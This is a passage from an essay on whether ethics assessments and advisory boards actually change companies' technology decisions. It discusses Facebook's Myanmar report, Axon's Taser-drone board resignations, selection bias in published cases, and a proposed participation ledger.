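The last figure is a share of the roughly 64,000 posts and comments that Facebook acted on in three months, so it does not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed.

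Many of the changes also predate the report. Metcalf and colleagues partly credit the assessment with the removal of accounts linked to the military, but Facebook removed them in August, before BSR had finished, on the same day that UN investigators called for Myanmar's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide. BSR may have influenced the company through conversations during the summer, but the UN investigation is the more likely cause. BSR notes that some of its recommendations built on work already under way.

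One recommendation that Facebook had not already acted on was to write a human rights policy. Warofka said the company was looking into it, and Facebook published one in March 2021. Hakim complained in *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights* that this was eight years after Facebook learned of the hatred on its platform. Edelman's research gives most reason to doubt this type of change, because a company can adopt a policy without doing anything differently.

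Critics disagree about how far the report protected Facebook. Lawfare judged that it "somewhat downplays" the company's responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) observes that news outlets treated it as an admission of guilt, perhaps because of Warofka's post, although the report's findings read differently. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, argue that it missed the product's most important effects. They want assessments to start early, continue throughout a product's life, and examine its algorithms and business model as well as the society that uses it.

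This case fits the charge better than Amsterdam's. The assessment came late, Facebook paid for it and decided how to respond, and the most important change probably had another cause. But Facebook published the report, which gave critics something specific to attack.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon listened at first. In 2019 it accepted the board's recommendation not to put face recognition on its body cameras for the time being.

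The harder test came in 2022. The board voted eight to four against Axon's proposal for a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a much more ambitious plan to place Taser drones linked to surveillance cameras in schools. Board members had pleaded with the company not to announce it.

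Nine members resigned publicly. Axon paused the project as the resignations were becoming known, and Smith said that he wanted to consult more widely and that the announcement had only been meant to start a discussion.

The board's vote clearly did not stop Axon, which is what one would expect if the board were ethics-washing. The threat of a public walkout probably contributed to the pause, but people with no connection to the board had also criticized the plan heavily, and Axon gave up little by pausing a drone that did not exist yet. If the resignations made the difference, it was because the members were well known and could explain what had happened.

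The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Technology and public opinion may have changed enough since 2019 to justify reconsidering the board's original advice, but most of the people who gave it were no longer on the board to review it.

### Why published cases mislead

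| Case | Could outsiders block the plan? | Could the public see the findings? | Other pressure on the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Check | No | Yes, mostly | Poor pilot results, a recent scandal |
| Facial analysis | No | No | Years of criticism, rivals' retreats |
| Myanmar | No | Yes | UN investigation |
| Taser drone | No | Mainly after the resignations | Public outcry |

In all four cases the organisation changed course although no outside adviser could force it to. The advisers' lack of formal power therefore doesn't prove that participation is a sham. But each organisation was also under some other pressure, so the cases don't show what an assessment or an advisory panel would have achieved alone.

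These cases are also an unusual sample. Companies like to publicise an assessment that improved a product. If a team drops an idea after a bad review, nobody outside hears about it, and if a manager ignores a warning, the public usually finds out only through a leak, a lawsuit or a resignation. In New York, some employers hid poor bias audits despite a law meant to prevent this. Amsterdam's case is public largely because the city handed over its code and results when journalists asked. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

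A small difference in which cases become public can change whether assessments seem to work. Suppose 1,000 assessments conflict with companies' plans, and the companies change their plans in 200 of those cases. If companies publicise 20% of these successes and leaks reveal 1% of the 800 failures, the public will know of 40 successes and eight failures. Assessments will seem to work 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If companies instead publicise 2% of the successes and journalists expose 5% of the failures, assessments will seem to work 9% of the time.

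A fairer sample would be drawn from a complete list of assessments or consultations before anyone knew how they turned out. No large developer publishes such a list.

### The participation ledger

Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a record that could supply one. The "participation ledger" is a database that links what people contribute to what the developer does about it. For the interview tool, it might work like this:

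1. A tester who stammers reports that the tool marks her down for pauses. The ledger gives her report a permanent number, and records her role, her pay and what she has agreed to let the developer do with it.
2. Engineers stop scoring pauses. Their entry has to cite her report.
3. They turn her complaint into a test, for example 50 recorded answers, each with a second version that has the long pauses edited out. The tool fails if the two versions get noticeably different scores.
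4. The developer runs the test on the old version and the new one, and again after every update.
5. If a later version fails, a representative of the testers can use a "capability voucher" to ask for the scoring to be switched off until engineers fix it. If her test catches the fault, she can earn credit towards further pay.

With such a record, an auditor could count how many of a given year's contributions led to a change that passed its test. A low number would not prove ethics-washing, because some suggestions are mistaken or repeat others. A better check would be to have independent reviewers sort the contributions by how much they would cost the developer. If the developer had adopted nearly all the cheap ones and almost none of the expensive ones, without good reasons for refusing, the charge would look fairly strong.

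Existing projects don't publish good enough records to test the charge of ethics-washing. Mushkani checked the public documents of four participatory projects on urban planning and public space. Three projects gave a partial account of how participants' contributions had influenced the system, and the fourth gave none. Only one stated how it paid participants. The projects may keep better records in private, but outsiders can't use those.

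No organisation has yet used the ledger on a live system, though Mushkani has checked that software can store and validate sample entries. The ledger also relies on the developer to say which contributions led to which changes, so a company could credit testers with a fix it had already planned. It would be easy to detect if someone altered an entry later, but not if they left out an awkward complaint. Testers could reduce that problem by keeping copies of what they submitted.

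Mushkani warns that companies might focus on filling in the fields instead of sharing power, which would turn the ledger into another form of ethics-washing. Detailed records could also expose participants who criticise an employer or a government. A voucher is binding only where an organisation has agreed to obey it, for instance in a contract between a city and its supplier.

In the Amsterdam case, a ledger could easily have linked the Participation Council's complaint about year of birth to the removal of that variable and to a test that it stayed out. The council's main advice, however, was to abandon the project, which no engineer could turn into a change to the model. The ledger would have shown that this advice went unanswered for 20 months, but only a voucher that the city had agreed in advance to honour could have stopped the pilot.
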